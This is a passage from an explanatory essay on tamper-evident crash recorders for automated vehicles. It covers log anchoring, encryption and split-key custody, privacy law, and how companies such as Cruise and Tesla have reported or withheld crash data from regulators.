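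If the log is anchored every 60 seconds, up to a minute of it, and half a minute on average, depends on the vehicle's own hardware. In Tempe, 5.6 seconds passed between the first radar detection and the impact. A once-a-minute anchor would have had about a 9 percent chance of falling within that time, so the outside party would most likely have held nothing about Herzberg when the car struck her. Shaw's system had a similar weakness, because up to several hundred of the newest events at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint.

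Anchoring every second would narrow the gap and use less than nine megabytes of data per car per day. It would be better to send a root immediately after any important event, such as a takeover demand, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision. If the car had sent one at 18:31:15, anyone who later claimed that the demand dated from 18:31:06 would have to explain why the claim didn't match a root sent in between, or the time on the 18:31:15 root. Both methods fail if the car is in a tunnel or the collision destroys the antenna.

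A root that reaches the regulator just after the collision protects the record nearly as well as one that arrives before it. If the regulator has the final root two seconds after impact, no employee has had time to learn of the crash and edit the log. A program could edit it that quickly, but the company would have had to write that program beforehand, which is a much more serious fraud than changing one number under pressure, and easier to discover.

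If no root leaves the car, the record's protection depends on the recorder. It needs a sealed case and a chip that will not release its keys, and it must have erased the old ones. The Commission's "anti-tampering design" matters most for these few seconds, but unfortunately the rule doesn't specify what that design should achieve. Police could also anchor the record themselves by copying the final hash from the car before anyone tows it away.

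### When an entry is really saved

Computers often report data as written while it is still in temporary memory, because permanent storage is slower. If the power fails before the data reaches permanent storage, the data is lost. So a log could lose the entry about the collision even if its chain, keys and anchoring were perfectly designed.

Beshane argues that a system can't both confirm an entry before saving it and guarantee that the entry will survive a crash. Beshane's prototype therefore gives a signed receipt with each decision, stating whether the record had reached permanent storage at that point. With four processes working at once, a signed record left in temporary memory took a median of 0.14 milliseconds, and the system handled about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting for permanent storage raised the median to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 242 requests a second.

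At 70 mph, a car travels half a metre during a 16-millisecond delay. Much of that delay came from requests queueing behind one another. With only one process, it fell to about 4 milliseconds, in which the car travels 13 centimetres. Even the longer delay is much shorter than the 100 milliseconds between measurements in a recorder that takes ten a second. Detailed data could be stored in small batches, at the risk of losing the last batch.

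Shaw tested a stricter rule on software that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, for example to issue a $450 refund. The software had to save the record of each decision before announcing it. If it couldn't, it returned an error instead of a decision, and an agent set to "fail closed" then did nothing.

Shaw deliberately caused 13 kinds of fault, including a crashed database, a broken network connection and a full disk. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision the software announced appeared in the log exactly once. Shaw built both the system and the test, and ran everything on one laptop. The faults stopped programs but didn't cut the power, so the results don't show what would survive a power failure, which a collision can cause.

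The guarantee made decisions much slower. Saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds spent on each decision, or about 45 percent. One customer's log could typically support only 58.5 decisions a second before delays became too long. Only about 2.5 of the 12.9 milliseconds were spent waiting for the disk. By Shaw's estimate, messages to and from the database took about another 4.5, and most of the rest was probably spent preparing and hashing the entry. By comparison, adding a line to an ordinary file and forcing it onto the disk took 0.09 milliseconds. A recorder inside a car could work more like that, though Beshane's slower result shows that speed depends heavily on the storage hardware and how the software uses it.

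Because of the faults, the log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the agent and 4,548 that arrived after it had stopped waiting. The log listed every decision, but it was not a complete record of what the agent did. Similarly, a log entry showing that a car's software ordered emergency braking would not prove that the brakes came on, so the recorder needs a separate measurement from the brakes.

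### Whether a car should refuse to drive without a record

When software handles a refund, refusing to act is usually safe. The customer is annoyed, but the money stays where it is. Refusing to act is not a safe default for a car at 70 mph, because the car keeps moving whether or not the software makes a decision. If the software did not brake for a pedestrian because the recorder's memory was full, it would be putting the evidence ahead of the pedestrian's safety.

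Waiting can be as bad as refusing. In Shaw's system, the agent's software waited up to two seconds for an answer before timing out. A car at 70 mph covers 63 metres in that time, and Uber's one-second hold on braking showed how dangerous a deliberate delay can be. The European Commission's 2022 rules described braking for an emerging hazard as a function that works over milliseconds. The 2026 amendment dropped the reference to milliseconds but still refers to "immediate responsive actions to avoid crashes".

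Shaw also describes a draft standard for AI agents that requires a record before any high-risk action. That rule is sensible for deleting a database but wrong for emergency braking, which is among the highest-risk decisions a car makes and the one where delay is most dangerous. The software should send the command to the brakes and the entry to the recorder at the same time. A small power reserve, like the one that lets airbags fire after a battery fails, would let the recorder finish writing.

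Tracekit, another 2026 system that Shaw summarises, lets its users choose a different response for each kind of action. Some actions stop when the system can't sign a record, while others go ahead and leave a signed note of the gap. A car needs a similar mix. If the recorder isn't working before a journey, the automated system should not start, since nobody is in danger while the car is parked. If the recorder fails on the road, the car should keep driving safely, note the gap in a second memory, and end the journey soon.

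A car whose recorder fails should not stop just anywhere. The European rules define a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that reduces danger by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition, and stopping in a live motorway lane rarely meets that definition. The van in the example was standing still when the car hit it, and a car that stopped in its lane because of a faulty recorder could be hit in the same way. Driving on to the next exit without a full record is normally less risky.

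If gaps are allowed, a company might prefer a missing record to a damaging one. *AUDITA* treats destroyed evidence as uncertainty, so destroying evidence can never fully clear anyone. A regulator can also look for patterns across a fleet. If recorders aren't working 0.1 percent of the time, and three of a company's ten fatal crashes happen during gaps, the odds of that happening by chance are about one in eight million. Crashes do break recorders, so the regulator should count only the gaps that began before the impact.

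## Encrypting the record and deciding who can open it

A tamper-evident log may still be readable by anyone who gets hold of it. The European list puts a date and a GPS position on every entry, so a few months of entries from a private car could show where its owner lives, works and sees a doctor. The pictures described in the draft UN regulation would include the faces of passers-by. *A Distributed Approach to Privacy on the Cloud* (2015) warns that people could exploit crash data on a vehicle's location and the number and identity of its occupants.

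The record can also expose company secrets, because a list of everything the car detected, updated ten times a second, could reveal a lot to a competitor about weaknesses in the car's software. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) suggests that some developers may resist sharing crash data because it is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to keep the data from competitors, but not from investigators.

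### What encryption leaves undone

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (Veitas and Delaere, 2018) proposed a recorder that would ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data. Encryption by itself provides only confidentiality. Anyone who can reach the memory can erase an encrypted file even if they can't read it, and Mayer notes that someone may be able to wipe a connected car remotely. Losing the key is as bad as losing the file, so a company that destroys a 32-byte key in effect destroys the 280 megabytes of pictures it unlocks.

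Encryption can also shield a company from the people entitled to question it. If only the manufacturer has the key, investigators who have the recorder still need the manufacturer's help to read it. The manufacturer could refuse and say it was protecting its customers' privacy. If Uber had encrypted the Tempe data this way, the NTSB could have taken the car's memory and learned nothing from it about how the software classified Herzberg.

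A company might also hand over a false key. Decrypting with the wrong key usually produces gibberish, but Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard for preserving digital evidence, warn that it may be possible to choose a key that decrypts the data to something else. In the van crash, the car demanded a takeover at 18:31:15. Suppose the recorder uses a toy cipher that encrypts the 15 by adding a key of 20, and the log stores the result, 35, with its hash. If the company later claims that the key was 29, the 35 decrypts to 6, and the demand appears to date from 18:31:06. The hash still matches because nobody changed the 35. Real ciphers make this much harder, and the recorder can rule it out by also putting a hash of the true key in the log.

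### A fresh key for each event

Envelope encryption makes it possible to open one record without opening the rest. For each triggering event, the recorder creates a new random key, K, and uses it to encrypt the data. It then encrypts K itself, once for each authorised reader:

C = Encrypt(K, event data)

W₁ = Encrypt(first reader's public key, K)

W₂ = Encrypt(second reader's public key, K)

The recorder stores C, W₁ and W₂ and erases K. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the reader with the matching private key can recover K and use it to decrypt the data. The recorder encrypts the pictures only once, and each extra reader adds at most a couple of kilobytes.

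An investigator who obtains K for the van crash can read only the record of that crash. The recorder could also use separate keys for the flags, the measurements and the pictures. The woman in the driving seat could then read the flags that help to clear her without seeing any pedestrians' faces. The car's owner should not automatically get a key to every journey, because families, employees and rental customers share cars, as Mayer points out.

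Encrypting the record protects only the recorder's copy. The driving software needs the sensor data unencrypted, and the company may upload some of it for its own use. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a critical review, notes that manufacturers can sometimes read even an ordinary event data recorder remotely after a crash. Regulators therefore need rules for the company's copies too.

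### Four ways to hold the key

| Who holds the key | Who can block access | Who can abuse access |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | The manufacturer, by refusing, losing the key or going out of business | The manufacturer, by tracking customers or releasing only the records that favour it |
| Regulator alone | The regulator, perhaps to hide its own mistake in approving the car | The regulator, by tracking people, or anyone who breaks into its systems |
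| Independent custodian | The custodian, through incompetence or to please whoever pays it | The custodian's staff or a thief, if they also get the encrypted data |
| Split key, any two of three | Any two holders together | Any two holders together |

Giving the manufacturer the only key is the worst arrangement for accountability, because the company that has to answer for a crash would decide what anyone else can see. A regulator would be a better keyholder but may not be neutral. The NTSB listed Arizona's inadequate supervision among the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death, so the state had a reason to prefer that the record stay sealed. A store of keys to millions of cars' records would also attract spies and thieves.

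A custodian works best when it holds the keys and someone else holds the data. *A Distributed Approach to Privacy on the Cloud* describes a local authority that collects sealed bids for a contract. The bidders sign and encrypt their bids, and a central authority keeps the keys until the deadline. Neither authority can read a bid alone. The local authority can't alter a signed bid or delete one unnoticed, because the bid is signed and the central authority has a key for it. Similarly, a recorder could send the custodian a key after every crash, and a key without a matching record would show that a record was missing.

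Under all four arrangements, whoever has the only copy of the data can still block access by deleting it. The car should therefore send a second encrypted copy elsewhere, for instance to its insurer, which can store it without being able to read it.

### Splitting a key among three holders

The split key comes from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). A key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost in a single accident, while making copies gives thieves more chances to steal it. Encrypting the key with another key leaves the second key to protect. Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, but one point does not.

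Suppose the secret key is the number 7. The recorder picks a random slope, here 3, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Each holder gets the value at a different point:

- Manufacturer: f(1) = 10
- Regulator: f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- Court: f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

If the manufacturer refuses to cooperate, the regulator and the court can recover the key without it. The line rises from 2 at x = 2 to 5 at x = 3, so its slope is 3. Going back two steps from the regulator's point gives 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. If the regulator refuses, the manufacturer and the court can use their values of 10 and 5, which are two steps apart. Twice the slope is 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3 and the key is 10 − 3 = 7.

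One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The manufacturer knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but a secret of 7 with a slope of 3 fits that, and so does a secret of 4 with a slope of 6. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits with exactly one slope, and all are equally likely. A real system replaces 11 with a prime larger than any possible key, and each share is about as long as the key.

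In a car, the recorder would split K after each event, encrypt each share so only its holder could read it, and erase K. No institution would then have the whole key until two of them agreed to open the record. A computer would have to combine their shares, as in Shamir's example of a cheque-signing machine that briefly assembles a company's key from any three executives' cards and then destroys it. Whoever controls such a machine could secretly keep the key, but with envelope encryption that key opens the record of only one event.

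A holder could also block recovery by submitting a false share. If the manufacturer submits 9 instead of 10, combining it with the court's 5 gives a key of 0, and the record stays encrypted. Storing a hash of each share in the log would show whose share was wrong.

A two-of-three rule also lets the manufacturer and the regulator open a record without asking the court. Shamir's scheme can prevent this by giving more important holders more shares. If opening the record takes three shares, and the court has two while the others have one each, the court can open it with either of the others, but they can't open it without the court. However, a slow court can then delay everyone, and Shamir warned that such vetoes can paralyse a group. Waiting for a judge seems worthwhile for pictures of bystanders, but two of three is enough for the flags, which show little more than who was driving.

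### What privacy law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers data about any identifiable person, which can include a number plate or a private car's location history. Encrypted data is still covered while somebody holds the key. Companies may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and must delete it when they no longer need it. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* says that continuously storing a vehicle's video, location and speed appears to contradict privacy rules, and that a DSSAD would need consumers' approval. Relying on approval is a problem for a crash recorder because a pedestrian has no chance to give it and a reckless driver could withhold it. But the regulation also lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, so a law that specifies what to record and how long to keep it is a more reliable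 basis.

The U.S. Senate's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), which became federal law that December, makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else may access it only with permission from a court or similar authority, with the owner's consent, or for a federal safety investigation, emergency medical care or traffic safety research. Investigators and researchers must not disclose the owner's identity.

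The act protects drivers better from strangers than from companies. An owner can consent by accepting a subscription whose terms describe how the data will be used, and few people read those terms. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that consent from "an owner" is enough, even one who did not own the car when it crashed. An insurer that bought the wreck could therefore agree to a download that the driver opposed. National Law Review notes in its advice to employers that the data in a company's car belongs to the company, whoever is driving. A robotaxi company would therefore own the data about a crash that injured its passenger, and the passenger would need a court order to see it. The act might not cover a DSSAD's pictures, because the federal definition of an EDR excludes audio and video.

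UN Regulation No. 160 protects privacy mainly by keeping identifying details out of ordinary event data recorders (EDRs). It excludes the vehicle identification number and details of the driver, place and time. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) would extend the exclusion to information about "any user" and adapt the regulation to vehicles that either a person or an automated system can drive. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) has to record the time and place, because investigators need them to match its entries with a traffic light's timing or a witness's phone video. It therefore has to protect privacy by restricting who can read those details.

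### Whether the recorder is a surveillance camera

Even a well-encrypted recorder can be used for surveillance. If ten thousand cars stored everything their cameras saw, someone with access to the recordings could track a person across a city. The surest protection is not to store the data, because a future government could change the rules on who may open the files, and a split key is little help if that government controls the regulator and can pressure the courts.

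That is the argument for a short buffer and for saving data only around events. Retrieval tools cannot read an EDR's temporary memory. If a robotaxi drives 20 hours a day and saves one 14-second event a week, it keeps data from 14 of the 504,000 seconds it drives that week, or about 0.003 percent. The cameras still capture everything, so inspectors would have to check that the software doesn't send the images elsewhere.

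The public seems to want crashes recorded. The ITU report describes a survey about a scenario in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl, Molly, as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. The great majority of respondents believed that automated cars would and should record the accident, stop and call the police. Respondents were less willing to pay for these features than to say they wanted them, which suggests that demand from buyers alone won't make manufacturers install them. People who want such accidents recorded may also object to being filmed on the way to work. Storing data only when a crash occurs can satisfy both wishes, if the car detects that it has hit someone.

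Redaction can protect bystanders whose faces appear in a saved event. Gondrom and colleagues' standard uses Merkle trees, so the archive can delete one item, keep its hash, and still prove that the others are genuine. Blurring a face would change the hash of the whole picture, so the picture could no longer be proved genuine. The recorder could instead divide each picture into tiles and hash them separately, so that the archive could remove only the tiles with a face in them. For 560 pictures of 144 tiles each, the hashes would take up 2.6 megabytes, less than 1 percent of the size of the pictures.

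Short items, such as number plates, need more care. A fast computer could hash all of the about 78 billion possible seven-character plates within minutes to find which one matched a redacted entry. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number to each item before hashing it, and the archive must delete that number along with the item.

Someone also has to decide what to redact, and if that is the manufacturer, it might remove the tile that shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. It is safer to keep the complete record encrypted under the split key while the case lasts and give redacted copies to everyone who doesn't need the full version.

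### Records that outlast their cryptography

Vasquez pleaded guilty more than five years after the Tempe crash. Other cases can take longer, because many countries let a person injured as a child sue after reaching adulthood. Gondrom and colleagues note that some archives must keep signed data for 30 years or more, and that the algorithms protecting it may weaken in that time.

Unlike weak encryption, a weak signature algorithm would let a forger produce a false log with a valid signature, but an archive can guard against this by renewing its timestamps. A timestamp is a signed statement from an independent authority that a certain hash existed at a certain time. Suppose an authority timestamps the van log's root in 2027. In 2032, researchers begin to doubt the algorithm behind its signature, so the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one made with a stronger algorithm. In 2038,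 a court can confirm that the old timestamp already existed in 2032, when nobody could yet have forged it. If the hash function is failing, the archive has to rehash the original data with a stronger function, together with all the earlier timestamps, and have the result timestamped.

Weak encryption has no such remedy. Anyone who copied the encrypted log in 2027 can wait until the algorithm is broken and then read the copy, even if the archive has re-encrypted its own. Replacing the encryption also changes the stored data, so the old timestamps no longer match it. Gondrom and colleagues suggest that a notary could certify the conversion. An archive could also put the old encrypted file, unchanged, inside a newly encrypted one.

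Shares can leak over the years too, as staff leave and systems fail, but the holders can replace them without changing the key. In the example, they could choose a random number, say 2, multiply it by each holder's position on the line, and add the result to that holder's share. The shares of 10, 2 and 5 become 1, 6 and 0, which lie on the line 7 + 5x and still give 7. A thief who combined the manufacturer's old 10 with the regulator's new 6 would get 3 instead of 7. The holders must keep the random number secret and then delete it, because the thief could use it to update the stolen share.

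These precautions became more urgent on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years ahead of plan. Three days earlier, the NSA (the American codebreaking agency) and two other government offices had also said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

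None of them named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for signatures and key exchange, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He notes that the agency told operators to look for these curves in their systems but did not single out larger curves or RSA, an older method. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Car makers should plan as if Valsorda is right, because small devices often use these curves and a recorder may need them to sign its log and encrypt its keys.

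The announcement also exposed a limit of renewed timestamps, which work only if the archive renews them before anyone can forge the old ones. The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. That is sensible for security, but it means a court cannot tell when signatures made with the affected algorithms stopped being trustworthy. Somebody else may also have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two sets of timestamps, from different authorities using different algorithms. A root that an insurer has held since the day of the crash can also reveal a changed log, even if every signature has become worthless.

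No advance in mathematics could break Shamir's split, since one share fits every possible key equally well. But an advance might break the encryption that protects each share on its way to its holder. A thief with a copy of the stored file could then decrypt all three shares and open the record without asking anyone. The safest course for now is to encrypt each share with an old and a new algorithm together, so that a thief has to break both. Valsorda recommends this kind of combination for internet connections.

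New algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's researchers, using one of its AI models, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher a recorder would most likely use for the event data, but not on the full version. NIST (2026), the agency that sets American cryptographic standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But a car sold in 2027 may still be on the road in 2042, so its recorder must be able to accept new algorithms. The car must also verify those updates with a signature scheme that is still secure, or an attacker could take over the recorder with a forged update.

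## Getting the record to investigators

A secure, up-to-date recorder is no use to a victim's family if nobody outside the company reads its data. After a crash, somebody has to preserve the record, report the crash to the authorities, hand over the data, decode it, and publish enough for others to judge the result.

### Preserving the record

After the van crash, police officers and a tow-truck driver would be the first people near the recorder, and they could damage the evidence by accident. If a mechanic reconnects the battery, for example, the recorder may start up and write new entries over old ones. Police need to keep the power off until someone has copied the memory, and they need to stop the owner's insurer from scrapping the car.

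German law sets unusually clear retention periods. A Level 3 car must store the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. Whoever holds this data must delete it after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Three years is slightly too short, because most German injury claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the victim learned of them. Someone hurt in January 2027 could usually sue until the end of 2030, but the data could be deleted in January 2030.

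California's vehicle code requires a self-driving car to store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can overwrite. The data must be kept for three years. A 30-second record would cover both the 5.6 seconds that mattered in the Tempe crash and a takeover demand made 14 seconds before impact.

### Notifying the authorities

In the United States, companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. The NTSB is a separate agency with no regulatory power. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since June 16, 2025, and binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. These companies must report a crash if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was engaged at any time during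 the crash or the 30 seconds before it. An attempt to switch the system on counts even if the system did not engage.

On April 28, 2026, California aligned its collision reports with the federal ones and added several reports of its own, which the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists.

| Regulator | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist; for an ADS, also a vehicle towed away | Five calendar days after notice |
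| NHTSA | Other ADS crashes likely to cost over $1,000, or any damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month |
| NHTSA | Important new information about a crash in the top row | 15th of the next month |
| California DMV | Braking events during testing | 30th of the next month |
| California DMV | Miles driven, immobilised cars and certain system failures, depending on the permit | Monthly in testing, quarterly once deployed |
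| California DMV | A police notice of noncompliance | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

The federal reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly to include press reports, customer complaints and unverified allegations. But if the company's own systems miss a crash and nobody complains, the company has no notice of it, so no deadline applies.

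In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla over reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed 123 potentially late reports and asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash. It also asked about crashes that customers had told Tesla about but Tesla might never have reported.

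A late report can delay the discovery of a fault. Tesla waited until June 27, 2024 to report a fatal crash that happened on November 28, 2023 and involved Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) notes that the day after reporting the crash, Tesla began updating the software that detects when the cameras cannot see properly. Tesla's analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation. The dates do not prove that the report prompted the update, but a prompt report would have let the agency start asking questions seven months sooner. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led it to report too few of these crashes.

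Police may not know that a system was on. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed a grass median in New Jersey and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV, and state police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance "Verified Engaged". Given the 30-second rule, the system could have switched off before the car left the road. But officers who think a driver simply lost control have no reason to ask for the data that would show whether it had, and the federal order does not require the company to tell them the system was engaged.

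NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced in May that the order would stay unchanged for now. It runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation. Some commenters had asked for independent verification of the reports. The agency replied that checking would delay them, and that "cryptographic audit ledgers" fell outside the scope of a reporting scheme. Its point about delay is reasonable for a first report, which is only meant to show whether a crash deserves a closer look. But a company could anchor its log without delaying that report by including the log's latest hash in it.

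According to UN News, UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN's vehicle forum approved in June 2026, will require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting on how their vehicles perform on the road. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already impose a version of this duty. Manufacturers must notify the authorities of safety-critical occurrences immediately, report within a month on other problems they need to fix, and submit a report every year. This reporting reveals patterns that single crash reports miss, but the manufacturer interprets its data before anyone else sees it.

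### What Cruise showed the regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped.

The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that later examined the data, found that one of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

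Cruise met several regulators by video call the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response. The employees on the calls did not mention the dragging because they meant to play the full video and let regulators see it for themselves. Poor internet connections seem to have spoiled the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the second movement from another government agency. The department received the full video on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shown the department the full video at the first meeting. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging.

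Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise was paying the firm, so its view of the company's motives deserves some caution. But even by the firm's account, Cruise left officials to notice the dragging for themselves in a video that might not play. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which a bad connection could not explain.

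The consequences came from four authorities:

- On October 24, 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.
- In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, approved a penalty of $112,500.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

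The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days of the suspension, and its chief executive resigned the following month.

Even without video, a few seconds of wheel-speed data would have shown the Department of Motor Vehicles that the car had moved again. The flags on the European list, which cover collisions and safe stops, would also have shown it. The department had no copy of the record, so it depended on Cruise's presentation.

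### Handing it over and decoding it

Authorities that want the underlying data usually have to demand it. NHTSA can order a company to answer questions, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas. In Germany, the keeper of a Level 4 vehicle must give its stored data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. People with a claim from an accident can also ask the keeper for the data they need to pursue it. That helps the family of the dead van driver, who would otherwise depend on prosecutors to share their findings. But a private keeper may not know how to extract the data, so the manufacturer has to make extraction possible.

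Once the relevant part of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act* is in force, statutory inspectors will investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, with powers to enter premises, examine vehicles and demand information. A company that withholds or falsifies safety information will also commit a crime, and the individuals responsible could face up to 14 years in prison if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. If Cruise had been operating under those rules, its managers would have had a much stronger reason to mention the dragging.

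Investigators may be unable to read even a complete log. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing its driver. No commercial tool could read the data in the car's control unit, so the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to convert it into usable figures with its own software. American rules require manufacturers to make a retrieval tool commercially available for any ordinary event data recorder they fit, but not for the much larger logs of an automated driving system. A published data format would solve part of the problem, but investigators also need the decryption key and documents that explain what each field means. Without those documents, only the company's engineers may know whether the entry "state 14" means the car was braking or waiting to brake.

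### Publishing it

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA tells companies to keep these requests narrow and to bracket the words in the account that they want withheld.

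Tesla redacts all three items in nearly all its reports. Lambert (2026) calculated in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla had blacked out 99.9 percent of its written accounts, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla has filed roughly 85 percent of the industry's reports on Level 2 systems. Lambert acknowledges that this is not necessarily a sign of danger, since Tesla drivers probably drive more miles with these systems than anyone else.

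In October 2025, two Teslas with driver assistance engaged stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted the account of each crash, the software version and the operating-area field. The public therefore cannot tell whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars, or whether other Teslas still run the same version.

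When Tesla sent the regulator data on eight reported crashes in March 2026, its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) argued that publication would cause "substantial competitive harm" because the data revealed how its software worked, what its cars recorded and transmitted, and how the company investigated incidents. A detailed log could help a competitor, but a statement that the car stopped in the middle lane for no apparent reason would help very little, and Tesla's competitors publish such statements about their own cars. In May 2026, Tesla stopped withholding its accounts of robotaxi crashes.

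Hiding parts of a crash report from the public is less serious than hiding them from the regulator, which receives the unredacted report. But it prevents anyone else from checking the regulator's work. NHTSA says it cannot give confidential information even to state governments, so a state that wants the redacted part of a report about a crash on its own roads has to get it from the company.

The largest dispute of 2026 concerned the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. On September 3, the day the car entered commercial service in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, with up to $139 million in penalties at stake (Lambert, *NHTSA orders Tesla to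 prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026). One question was how the car could satisfy a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that Tesla's public response was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Tesla had made similar claims before. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire answer in the investigation of poor visibility, which left nothing to publish. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked for confidentiality for marked parts of its answers about late crash reports.

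Some of the Cybercab file may well deserve protection, such as test results that reveal how the hardware works. But an argument that a braking standard does not apply to a car without pedals is legal reasoning, which competitors probably could not exploit. Passengers and other road users have a strong interest in reading it because no official approved the car before it went on sale.

European approval happens before sale, but it can be just as opaque. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the supervised version of Full Self-Driving in April 2026 and then, at Tesla's request, sealed its safety review as commercially secret. Popa reported in September that an EU-wide vote on the system was due in October. People elsewhere in Europe were being asked to trust an assessment they could not read. The authority could have published its reasoning without the technical details, as courts do when a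 judgment involves trade secrets.

### Crash reports without mileage

Published reports are also supposed to show whether automated cars are safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) explains that the researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This made the comparison fairer, because robotaxi companies report scrapes that most drivers would not.

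Getting that result from the federal data took a lot of work. The researchers first removed hundreds of redundant records from the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had filed between 2021 and 2024. They then discarded incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened, which eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details. The 2025 changes to the order should reduce duplication, since usually only one company now has to report each crash.

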